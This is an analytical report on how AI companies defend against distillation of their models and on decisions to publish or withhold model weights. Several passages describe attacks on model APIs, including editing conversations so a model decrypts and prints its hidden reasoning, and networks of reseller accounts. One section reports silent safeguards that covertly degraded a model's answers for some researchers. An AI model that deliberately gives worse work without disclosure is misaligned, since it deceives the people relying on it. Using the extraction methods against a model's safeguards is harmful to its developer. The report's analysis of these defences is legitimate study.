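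Judging by the dates, the defences are a more likely explanation for the first part of GLM-5.5's delay than for the rest. The US government announced its latest chip rule only in mid-November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. The rule can hardly have caused much of the slip from November to December, unless data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away. But it is the stated reason for a possible slip into 2027. The forecast for Kimi K4 also depends on computing power, and The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive for Kimi K3.

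The delay could have other causes. Developers often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons, and a Chinese company may find it less embarrassing to blame American restrictions than its own engineering. The collecting that Anthropic alleges also took place in June and July, before its new measures. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu should already have had a good deal of material for GLM-5.5 by the time they took effect. Even if the measures caused the whole delay, they would have slowed Zhipu by only a month or two.

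A company that loses one teacher can also look for another. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If Reuters is right, the switch is some evidence that distillation matters to Moonshot. However, losing Claude then sets Moonshot back only by the difference between Claude and the next best teacher. In February, Lambert thought Claude was unusually valuable for teaching a model to carry out long tasks on its own, but he expected rivals to catch up within months.

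The chip rule makes later delays even harder to interpret. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry group, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available to train on them. A company short of chips therefore gets less from the answers it has, and has more reason to want new ones. Losing access to both chips and answers may hurt more than the two separate losses added together, and nobody can tell from a late release date how much each contributed. Better evidence would come from a developer that lost access to American teacher models but kept its chips, or the reverse.

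## Hidden reasoning and tighter access to model APIs

Anthropic's new defences may have delayed GLM-5.5 by a month or two. American developers had been limiting what API customers could see since early 2024, and some of the main restrictions came before anyone publicly accused a Chinese company of large-scale distillation. Developers now often say these restrictions are a defence against distillation, but their original reasons were more mixed.

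### Restrictions before 2026

| Date | Developer | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI, Google | Limited what customers could learn from token probabilities | Researchers had recovered part of a model |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Blocked API traffic from China and other unsupported places | Enforcing its list of supported countries |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Hid o1's reasoning | User experience, competition and monitoring |
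| April 2025 | OpenAI | Required identity checks for its most advanced models | Breaches of its usage policies |
| May 2025 | Google | Replaced Gemini's reasoning with summaries | Easier reading and debugging |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Summarised Claude 4's longer reasoning | Preventing misuse |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Banned Chinese-controlled companies everywhere | National security, including distillation |

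The change in March 2024 has the clearest cause. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that token probabilities reveal some information about a model's weights. At each step, a language model computes a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, then multiplies it by a large matrix, the model's last layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores contain much less independent information than a full set of unrelated scores would. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list, and then most of the information in the matrix. The researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000.

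The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and reported that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. There is no sign that either company had already planned to do so, so the discovery changed their policy. But this was a research demonstration, not a theft, and the last layer of a model can't be used on its own to answer questions. The fix was also an easy decision because it had little effect on most customers.

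OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning affected far more people. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw only a summary of the reasoning. API customers did not see even a summary, though they paid for every reasoning token. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It thought that monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to be polite or compliant. It also did not want to show customers reasoning that lacked this training.

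The accusation against DeepSeek came four months later, so it cannot have caused this decision. OpenAI may well have feared copying in general, since "competitive advantage" would cover that. R1's first visible effect on OpenAI's policy was to make it slightly more open. DeepSeek let users read R1's full traces, and in February 2025 OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. A few days earlier, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had explained on Reddit why it might not show everything: "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation".

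Google's motive is harder to judge. Its first Gemini reasoning models displayed their traces, which researchers used in their own work. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with Gemini's traces and answers, and the resulting model beat the o1 preview on competition mathematics. A few months later Google replaced the traces with summaries, and developers who had relied on the traces to debug their applications complained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably feared distillation. That is a sensible guess from someone who trains models, but Google did not give distillation as a reason.

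Anthropic made a similar change the same week. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to summarise longer reasoning traces. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* measured how many characters each model displayed per token billed. Open-weight models, which show all their reasoning, displayed 3 to 3.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, displayed 2.8, which suggests that its traces were mostly intact.

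Three competitors had hidden some or all of their models' reasoning within nine months, and only OpenAI had publicly complained of being copied. A shared commercial interest explains this better than any one event. But R1 and s1 had just shown how useful reasoning traces were for training, so copying may have hastened the change at Google and Anthropic.

### Identity checks and regional bans

OpenAI did not offer its API in China, but many developers there used it anyway until July 2024, when the company began blocking their traffic. In April 2025 it introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

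OpenAI's stated reason for the checks was that a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies. TechCrunch suggested that the checks might also be meant to prevent copying, since OpenAI had been investigating DeepSeek that winter. OpenAI's reason is broad enough to include distillation, fraud and hacking, so the accusation against DeepSeek may have hastened the checks or had nothing to do with them.

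Identity checks make it harder for a copier to avoid per-customer limits by opening more accounts. If every account needed its own identity document, a network of 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 documents. Resellers can buy or fake them, but each one costs money and may expose the network.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions where it did not sell Claude, such as China. Until then, a Chinese company could become a customer through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Anthropic's main argument was that the law in such regions can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It added that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

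An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. This suggests that Anthropic's stated reasons were sincere, although holding back a future competitor could be worth more. Anthropic published its first accusations five months later and has not said when it first detected the campaigns. Its security argument would have been enough on its own, so distillation was probably only a justification for the ban and not its cause.

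The ban did not stop Chinese companies from obtaining Claude's answers, if Anthropic's later accusations are right. All the campaigns Anthropic has dated took place after the ban. The ban may have made such campaigns harder to trace, because a subsidiary that used to buy access under its own name now had to go through a reseller, where its requests mixed with other customers' requests.

In February 2026 Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said were most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies therefore now have to prove more about themselves.

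### Preserved thinking

Hiding a model's reasoning trace from customers is harder with some APIs because the customer has to send the trace back. With every request to Claude's API, the customer's program must send the system prompt (the standing instructions), the list of tools Claude may use and all the earlier messages. It also sends back Claude's "thinking blocks", which contain the earlier reasoning in encrypted form, so that Claude can continue from where it left off.

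Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers could not decrypt a block themselves, but could get Claude to decrypt it and print the reasoning by editing the conversation that preceded it. Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a related way that researchers found to recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. It stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies.

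Anthropic's API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the affected blocks. Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning, and the API reports which blocks it removed. Anthropic recommends removing blocks only as a stopgap, because Claude may have to write many more tokens to make up for the missing reasoning.

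A second rule, on some models, lets Claude read a block only if the request comes from the account that created the block or a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and continues without an error.

| Model | Checks edits on accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Checks edits on older accounts | Limits blocks to the original or linked accounts |
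|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The account rule protects privacy, because an encrypted block in a leaked transcript might contain somebody's personal information. It also stops a copier whose accounts Anthropic has closed from using a new account to extract the reasoning in saved transcripts.

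Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation from them. That spared established customers but gave resellers a reason to keep or buy older accounts. Anthropic closed this gap only for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rules also cover Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which matters because resellers spread their requests across several platforms.

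Legitimate developers edit conversations too. A program working on a long task often saves space by replacing the early part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic thinks this is the most likely reason an application would need changes. Other applications insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools halfway through. In the API, all of these resemble the edits a copier would make.

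Anthropic offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes, both still in beta, that do not trigger the check. Developers who adopt them become more dependent on Anthropic and will find it harder to write one program that works with several companies' models. Anthropic also gains an advantage over competing coding tools, whether or not it intended to, because those tools have to be rewritten around the new rule, while its own products, such as Claude Code, already handle thinking blocks correctly.

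The evidence that distillation caused this restriction is stronger than it is for any of the earlier ones. The new rule came weeks after the campaigns Anthropic dates to May through July, Anthropic names distillation as the reason, and the check targets one copying technique so specifically that it would make little sense for any other purpose. Anthropic had already said in February that it was developing API-level safeguards, but that plan was also a response to distillation. The verdict is *changed*.

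### Classifiers and their results

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that check customers' requests for signs of distillation. Some check for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. The classifiers work in two stages. In a typical two-stage system, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic, and a slower, more thorough second stage examines only what the first flags. If the first stage wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the system would block 0.08% of legitimate requests.

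Anthropic puts its classifiers' false positive rate at under 0.1%. Even at that rate, many of the blocked requests could come from honest customers, because copying is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a copier, and the classifiers catch 95% of those and wrongly block 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, they would block 950 from copiers and 999 from honest customers. More than half of the blocks would be mistakes, though a typical customer would hardly ever notice the classifiers.

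Anthropic also charges for blocked requests. This makes it expensive for a copier who pays with real money to keep rewording a request until it gets through, but it also means that honest customers can pay for answers they never receive.

Anthropic's reported cut of 90 to 99% refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

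On Lambert's assumptions, cutting the tokens Alibaba allegedly collected by 90% would leave 150 to 380 billion, and cutting them by 99% would leave 15 to 38 billion. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 took about 20 billion, so even the larger cut could leave a copier with enough for a useful round of training. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens, while the exchanges also included ordinary answers.

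There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who finds a new method will at first appear to have been stopped. The company described the evidence as early and published it only six weeks after the first new accounts came under the rule. Still, a fall of at least tenfold would be hard to explain by chance.

The defences also cost Anthropic revenue, because a copier who pays with genuine payment cards is a large customer. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have exaggerated the problem merely to justify the restrictions, though it would be willing to give up some sales to slow a competitor.

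### The invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic caused a much bigger argument in June 2026, when it first released Claude Fable 5. The launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic told the user. But the system card, a technical document published with the model, described other safeguards that took effect without notice to the user.

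According to the system card, quoted at length in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), these hidden safeguards applied to "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for training large models or designing AI chips. People doing this work could get worse answers without knowing it. The safeguards for "cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts" were visible, and suspected distillers could see that they had been switched to Opus 4.8. This contradicts some later accounts, which say that Anthropic secretly gave suspected distillers worse answers.

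In those cases Fable itself still answered, but Anthropic could make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that safeguards would work on "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic can enforce that ban through software, even though a court might well refuse to enforce it.

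Researchers objected strongly. Many of them, including some who study AI safety, train models or build tools for training them, and they could not tell whether Anthropic would count their work as frontier development. A bad answer from Fable might be an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. The low estimate of affected traffic did little to reassure them, because everyone working near the boundary had reason to doubt every answer. Users also could not report false positives they could not see, so these would have been harder for Anthropic to correct. The essay on the silent safeguards added the political objection that a few people at one company had decided which AI research everyone else could use the best model for.

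A serious argument for secrecy is that a visible warning shows an attacker that an attempt has failed, and automated attacks use this signal to improve the next attempt. But the essay questions why Anthropic would then use visible safeguards for hacking, where a successful attack could do more harm.

Anthropic said it had used invisible safeguards mostly to release Fable sooner. Visible safeguards have to withstand probing, which takes time to get right, while invisible ones could be narrower, with few false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that the company apologised and admitted to WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June, within days of the release, Anthropic had promised that flagged requests about AI development would also switch visibly to Opus 4.8.

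After the reversal, Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. One commenter on the essay reported that Fable had already handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task that seems far from building a frontier model. The commenter knew about the switch only because Anthropic now announced it, and still thought the work was good.

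Anthropic used the hidden safeguards to avoid speeding up other developers' research, and they had little to do with distillation. Fable could speed up that research by helping an engineer with a training system, even if nobody trained on its answers. The visible fallback did apply to distillation, but it still gave the copier an answer from Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic later used as the teacher in its own distillation experiment.

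### Traces that are bad for training

A developer could also show users a reasoning trace but alter it to make it less useful for training another model. Ordinary paraphrasing does little, because a student model can learn the same steps from different words, so the changes have to be designed specifically to disrupt the student's learning.

Yash Savani and colleagues proposed one way in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Before the teacher writes each token, their method estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, using a small proxy model in place of the copier's unknown one. It then shifts the teacher's choices towards the more harmful tokens. In simplified form,

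$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto p(v)\, e^{\lambda h_v}$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's usual probability for token $v$, $h_v$ is the estimated harm to a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher would write "add" with probability 0.6 and "combine" with 0.4, and that only "combine" is harmful, with $h = 1$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the weight of "combine" rises from 0.4 to 0.66, and its probability becomes 0.66 / (0.6 + 0.66), or 52%. Either word will do here, so the teacher loses nothing. With a much larger $\lambda$, it would start choosing words that spoil its own reasoning.

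The trace rewriting that Ma and colleagues tested avoids this trade-off because the second model leaves the answer correct and changes the trace only after the teacher has finished.

A determined copier has some ways around both methods. It could train a small student model on the traces first and discard them if the results are poor, or it could have another model check each step. It could also train only on the final answers, which are still correct, but it would then lose the benefit of the traces.

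A bigger problem is that a trace rewritten to mislead a student model could also mislead an honest customer, such as someone reading it to find out why an AI agent deleted the wrong file. Rewriting traces without telling customers would invite the same objection as Fable's hidden safeguards. A short, accurate summary gives customers less information but does not mislead them. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. This could mean trace rewriting, but the company did not name a method.

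### OpenAI, Google and the next teacher

OpenAI's defences are now quite similar to Anthropic's. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, describes model training, safeguards on individual requests, and efforts to detect and disrupt whole campaigns. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API also ties hidden reasoning to the messages that preceded it. If a customer edits one of those messages, OpenAI drops the reasoning that followed, whereas Anthropic returns an error by default. OpenAI's approach breaks fewer applications, but developers may not realise why a model has suddenly become worse at a task. OpenAI also scans what its models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

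In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, collecting 1,000 reasoning traces would take about 1,850 attempts with the older model and 500,000 with the newer one. Someone could still extract an occasional trace from the newer model, but collecting them in bulk would be slow, expensive and conspicuous. The tests covered attacks that OpenAI's testers knew about, so other methods could succeed more often.

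Like the other two, Google shows summaries and returns the full reasoning to API customers only in encrypted form. When it disclosed the campaign of 100,000 prompts in February, it said its systems had detected the attack as it happened and protected Gemini's internal reasoning. It has described its defences in less detail than the other two.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for these reasoning tokens and need them. He argues that a trace often shows the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions, and that without it a mistake may go unnoticed until the agent has done some damage. He admits that traces are not always reliable. His objection is strongest for companies that let agents work unsupervised for hours. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which hid o1's traces partly so that it could monitor them for the same kind of problem. OpenAI can still monitor the traces,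 while its customers have to rely on summaries or on OpenAI.

The benefit of these defences depends on what other developers do, because a copier can use any good teacher model that is easy to access. Anthropic says Zhipu chose its targets partly by how well they were protected, and Reuters reported that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% could be accurate for Claude while copiers across the industry lost much less.

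This also weakens each company's incentive to spend money on defences that protect everyone. A developer that hides its own traces gains even if the copying moves to a competitor, and may gain more if it does. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing information. In February, Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include all three companies, calls the extraction of reasoning one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

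Even perfect cooperation among developers of closed models would not cover open-weight models. Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 can read its full reasoning traces, and its licence allows training on them. As long as the best open-weight models stay within months of the best closed ones, hiding a closed model's reasoning mainly protects its lead over them.

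## Decisions to publish or withhold weights since 2023

Open-weight models stay close behind closed ones because some developers keep publishing strong models. Since Llama 2 came out in July 2023, OpenAI has resumed publishing weights, Meta has stopped and started again, and Chinese companies have published the weights of models that no American open-weight model can match. The table compares ten decisions and the reasons each developer gave in its announcements.

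| Decision | Date | Reasons given | Leak or copying named? | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google publishes the small Gemma models | February 2024 | Helping developers and researchers build AI responsibly | No | Sold access to its stronger Gemini models |
| xAI publishes Grok-1 | March 2024 | None | No | Trailed OpenAI, which its founder was suing |
| Meta publishes Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Independence from rivals, wide access, safety | Yes, theft, as an argument for publishing | Lived on advertising |
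| DeepSeek publishes R1 | January 2025 | Supporting researchers | No | Had a hedge fund's money and a cheap API |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | August 2025 | Wide access, an American alternative | No | Launched the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | None | No | Sold access through its cloud business |
| Mistral publishes Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Helping developers | No | Sold API access and services to businesses |
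| Meta withholds Muse Spark | April 2026 | None | No | Trailed its rivals and was spending heavily |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Wide access, safety research | No | Had launched stronger closed models three days earlier |
| Reflection AI publishes Beam | October 2026 | Letting customers own their AI | No | A start-up with Nvidia's backing |

Only Meta mentioned leaks or copying, and it did so to argue for publishing. Announcements are weak evidence of motive because they are partly advertising, and companies seldom explain why they withhold weights. Meta's case is the most useful because it changed course twice and people inside the company talked to reporters about the first change.

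### Meta's retreat from open weights

In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg gave business reasons for publishing Llama 3.1 as well as the argument about theft. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could offer on phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also thought Meta would lose little advantage by publishing a model, since competition was so intense that no model would stay ahead for long.

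Even then he had not promised to publish everything. In an interview that April, he said Meta would withhold a model if some change in its abilities made release irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta made a similar promise in its Frontier AI Framework, saying it would not release a system it rated as high-risk until it had reduced the risk.

Zuckerberg sounded more doubtful about openness on 30 July 2025. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this to hint that the company might publish less.

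Mark Zuckerberg gave investors other reasons that day, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He added that his thinking had not changed much, because Meta had always kept some models to itself.

By then, Llama 4, which Meta had published in April 2025, had disappointed developers, and Zuckerberg had set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with expensive recruits from rival companies. Unnamed people cited in an article carried by Newsio (2025) said the failure of Llama 4 was a significant factor in his change of course on open release. Some of the recruits had questioned the open approach and wanted to build a stronger proprietary model. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta's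 next model, code-named Avocado, might be closed so that the company could sell access to it.

The best evidence that copying made Meta less open also comes from the Newsio article, which reports that some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in R1 and saw this as a risk of publishing. But Meta had published that architecture for others to build on, so this copying was permitted. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* reports that Meta was doing something similar itself, training Avocado with the help of several outside models, including one of Google's.

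Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first model from its new division on 8 April 2026. Meta withheld the weights without saying why, used the model in its own apps and offered an API only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) considered Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta hoped to publish future versions.

Zuckerberg came closest to an explanation in August, when he wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would resume publishing some models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggests that Meta had paused while it rebuilt its AI division, but it doesn't explain why a finished model had to stay closed in April. Meta's wish to catch up and sell access explains that better.

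On this evidence, copying at most helped some people inside Meta justify a decision that had other causes. Zuckerberg's public reasons were safety, the size of the models and the danger of helping competitors. He did not complain that anyone had copied Meta's models without permission.

### Which Muse weights are public

By mid-October 2026 Meta had published two of its Muse models and kept the strongest ones closed.

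| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Yes, under a permissive licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | No |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Yes, under a restrictive licence |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and is small enough for a personal computer. Meta made it by distilling the closed model Muse Spark, as Fortune reported, so it gave away some of Muse Spark's abilities in a smaller model.

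Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion parameters. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, but Lambert thought they were probably comparing it with the wrong version (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). It scored only one point lower than Muse Spark 1.2 on an index of general ability.

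Meta published these weights on 15 October, after replacing the model with Muse Spark 1.3 and three days after launching Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would publish version 1.3. Zuckerberg's August essay suggests a reason for the delay. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had cited the same intense competition to argue that Meta lost little by publishing.

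Meta's new release also weakens his 2025 argument about size. Muse Spark Open is about twice as large as the biggest Llama 3.1 model, yet Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes. Few people own such machines, but dozens of companies rent out suitable ones, and Meta released the model through several of them on the first day.

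Zuckerberg also defends distillation in the August essay. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted this. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that he said so while the Trump administration was promising to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models. Meta's position suits it because it is trying to catch up, just as OpenAI's and Anthropic's position suits them because they sell the best models.

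Meta's own licence was less generous. According to Lambert, products that use Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of banned uses, and any company whose total revenue, not just its revenue from the model, exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate agreement. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people can safely use those outputs to train other models. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

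### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, after withholding its language models' weights for more than five years. DeepSeek's success probably led it to do so sooner. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority.

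Two months later he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model. He said the company had considered this for a long time but had put other things first. In August he told CNBC that, if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He called this a factor in the decision, though not the only one.

Few other decisions in this history have such direct evidence. The policy followed the event, and the person in charge named the event as a reason, though he also mentioned an earlier intention. At least one other closed developer reacted the same way. Robin Li, founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued for years that closed models were better, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish its next Ernie model, and it did so that June. Baidu did not share OpenAI's concern about Chinese influence, so the most likely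 common cause is that customers could now get a strong model for free.

R1's success therefore hastened OpenAI's return to open weights. However, Altman may have claimed earlier plans to play down a retreat, in which case R1 changed the policy itself rather than just its timing. OpenAI's documents don't show which is true. The company had no public plan for an open model before January 2025, but Altman had good reason not to announce a plan it might never carry out.

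The role of unauthorised copying is harder to establish. If OpenAI was right that DeepSeek had distilled its models, some of the pressure on OpenAI came from its own outputs. But R1 would have put the same pressure on OpenAI if DeepSeek had used none of them, because DeepSeek changed the market by publishing a good model under the MIT licence.

OpenAI also gave up some of its protection against copying when it published gpt-oss. Anyone who runs the model can read its full reasoning traces, and the Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid training other models on them. OpenAI had hidden such traces since o1, partly for competitive reasons. It could reveal these because it was about to launch GPT-5 and because gpt-oss was roughly equal to o4-mini, which it had sold since April.

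Other motives may have contributed. OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a complement to its hosted models, useful to customers who need to keep data on their own computers. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing the company for abandoning its original mission, and releasing an open model slightly weakened that accusation. Both motives had existed for more than a year, so they explain the timing less well than R1 does.

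### Google, Mistral and xAI

Google, Mistral and xAI have each published some models while selling access to better ones.

In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google employee wrote that the LLaMA leak had given outside programmers their first really capable model, that they were catching up with Google, and that Google should publish some small models of its own. Google did roughly that nine months later with Gemma. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, and Google had published smaller language models, such as T5, long before the LLaMA leak. The LLaMA leak may have strengthened the case for releasing Gemma, but Google might have released it anyway.

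Releasing Gemma's weights costs Google little revenue. The models use some of the same research as Gemini but are much smaller, so a business that needs Gemini's abilities still has to pay for Gemini. Developers who learn to use Gemma may also become Google Cloud customers.

Mistral has alternated between publishing and withholding weights. It kept its first Mistral Large model closed, then published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 for research only and required businesses to buy a licence. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek's R1 came out, it announced that it would return to the Apache 2.0 licence for its general-purpose models. But it kept Mistral Medium 3 closed that May, then published the larger Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December. According to Lambert, by 17 October 2026 it had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet published the weights.

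Mistral's business explains its release of open weights better than the "miqu" leak does. Many of its customers are European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers without depending on American suppliers. Open weights attract such customers, and Mistral then earns money from support, customised models and access to its closed ones.

Musk's company xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI, when staying closed would have been embarrassing. He later said xAI would generally publish each model once its successor was mature. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which was by then well behind its best model, under a licence that bars people from using it to train other large models. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, though xAI waited longer.

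### Chinese developers

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company published its weights. He said that a closed model gave only a temporary advantage, because even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's team as its real advantage, and said publishing helped to attract good engineers. He could take this view more easily than most, since DeepSeek's money came from his hedge fund and not from customers.

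Other Chinese developers have more commercial reasons to publish. Many Western companies would hesitate to send confidential data to an API in China but will run a Chinese model on their own computers. Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips, and open weights let other companies provide the computing power. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked capacity. At the time, it was preparing to publish Kimi K3, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model.

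These advantages do not always outweigh the income from a closed model. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so smaller open models can bring it customers while the best model gives them a reason to pay. Google similarly publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed, although the two companies face different governments and different accusations of copying.

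Some developers have compromised by letting anyone download their weights but requiring larger businesses to sign an agreement. Lambert notes that Meta is one of several prominent open-model developers that do this in order to share in the revenue when other companies sell access to their models. Such licences work only against companies that a developer can find and sue, so they are more effective against large cloud providers than against anonymous copiers.

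### Beam and the American effort

*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that by 2026 many American companies were using Chinese open models because they cost less. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, Chinese companies would have more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one.

Reflection AI, a New York start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, began by building programming agents. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion, in a round led by Nvidia, to build open models. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, described DeepSeek and Qwen as a wake-up call and warned that other countries would otherwise set the world's standard for AI.

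Reflection introduced its first open model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, on 5 October 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported that the company also published the methods it used in the later stages of training, which helps other developers adapt the model or repeat the work.

Laskin argues for openness on the grounds of ownership, saying that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). A customer with the weights can keep using a model after its developer raises prices, closes an account or goes bankrupt.

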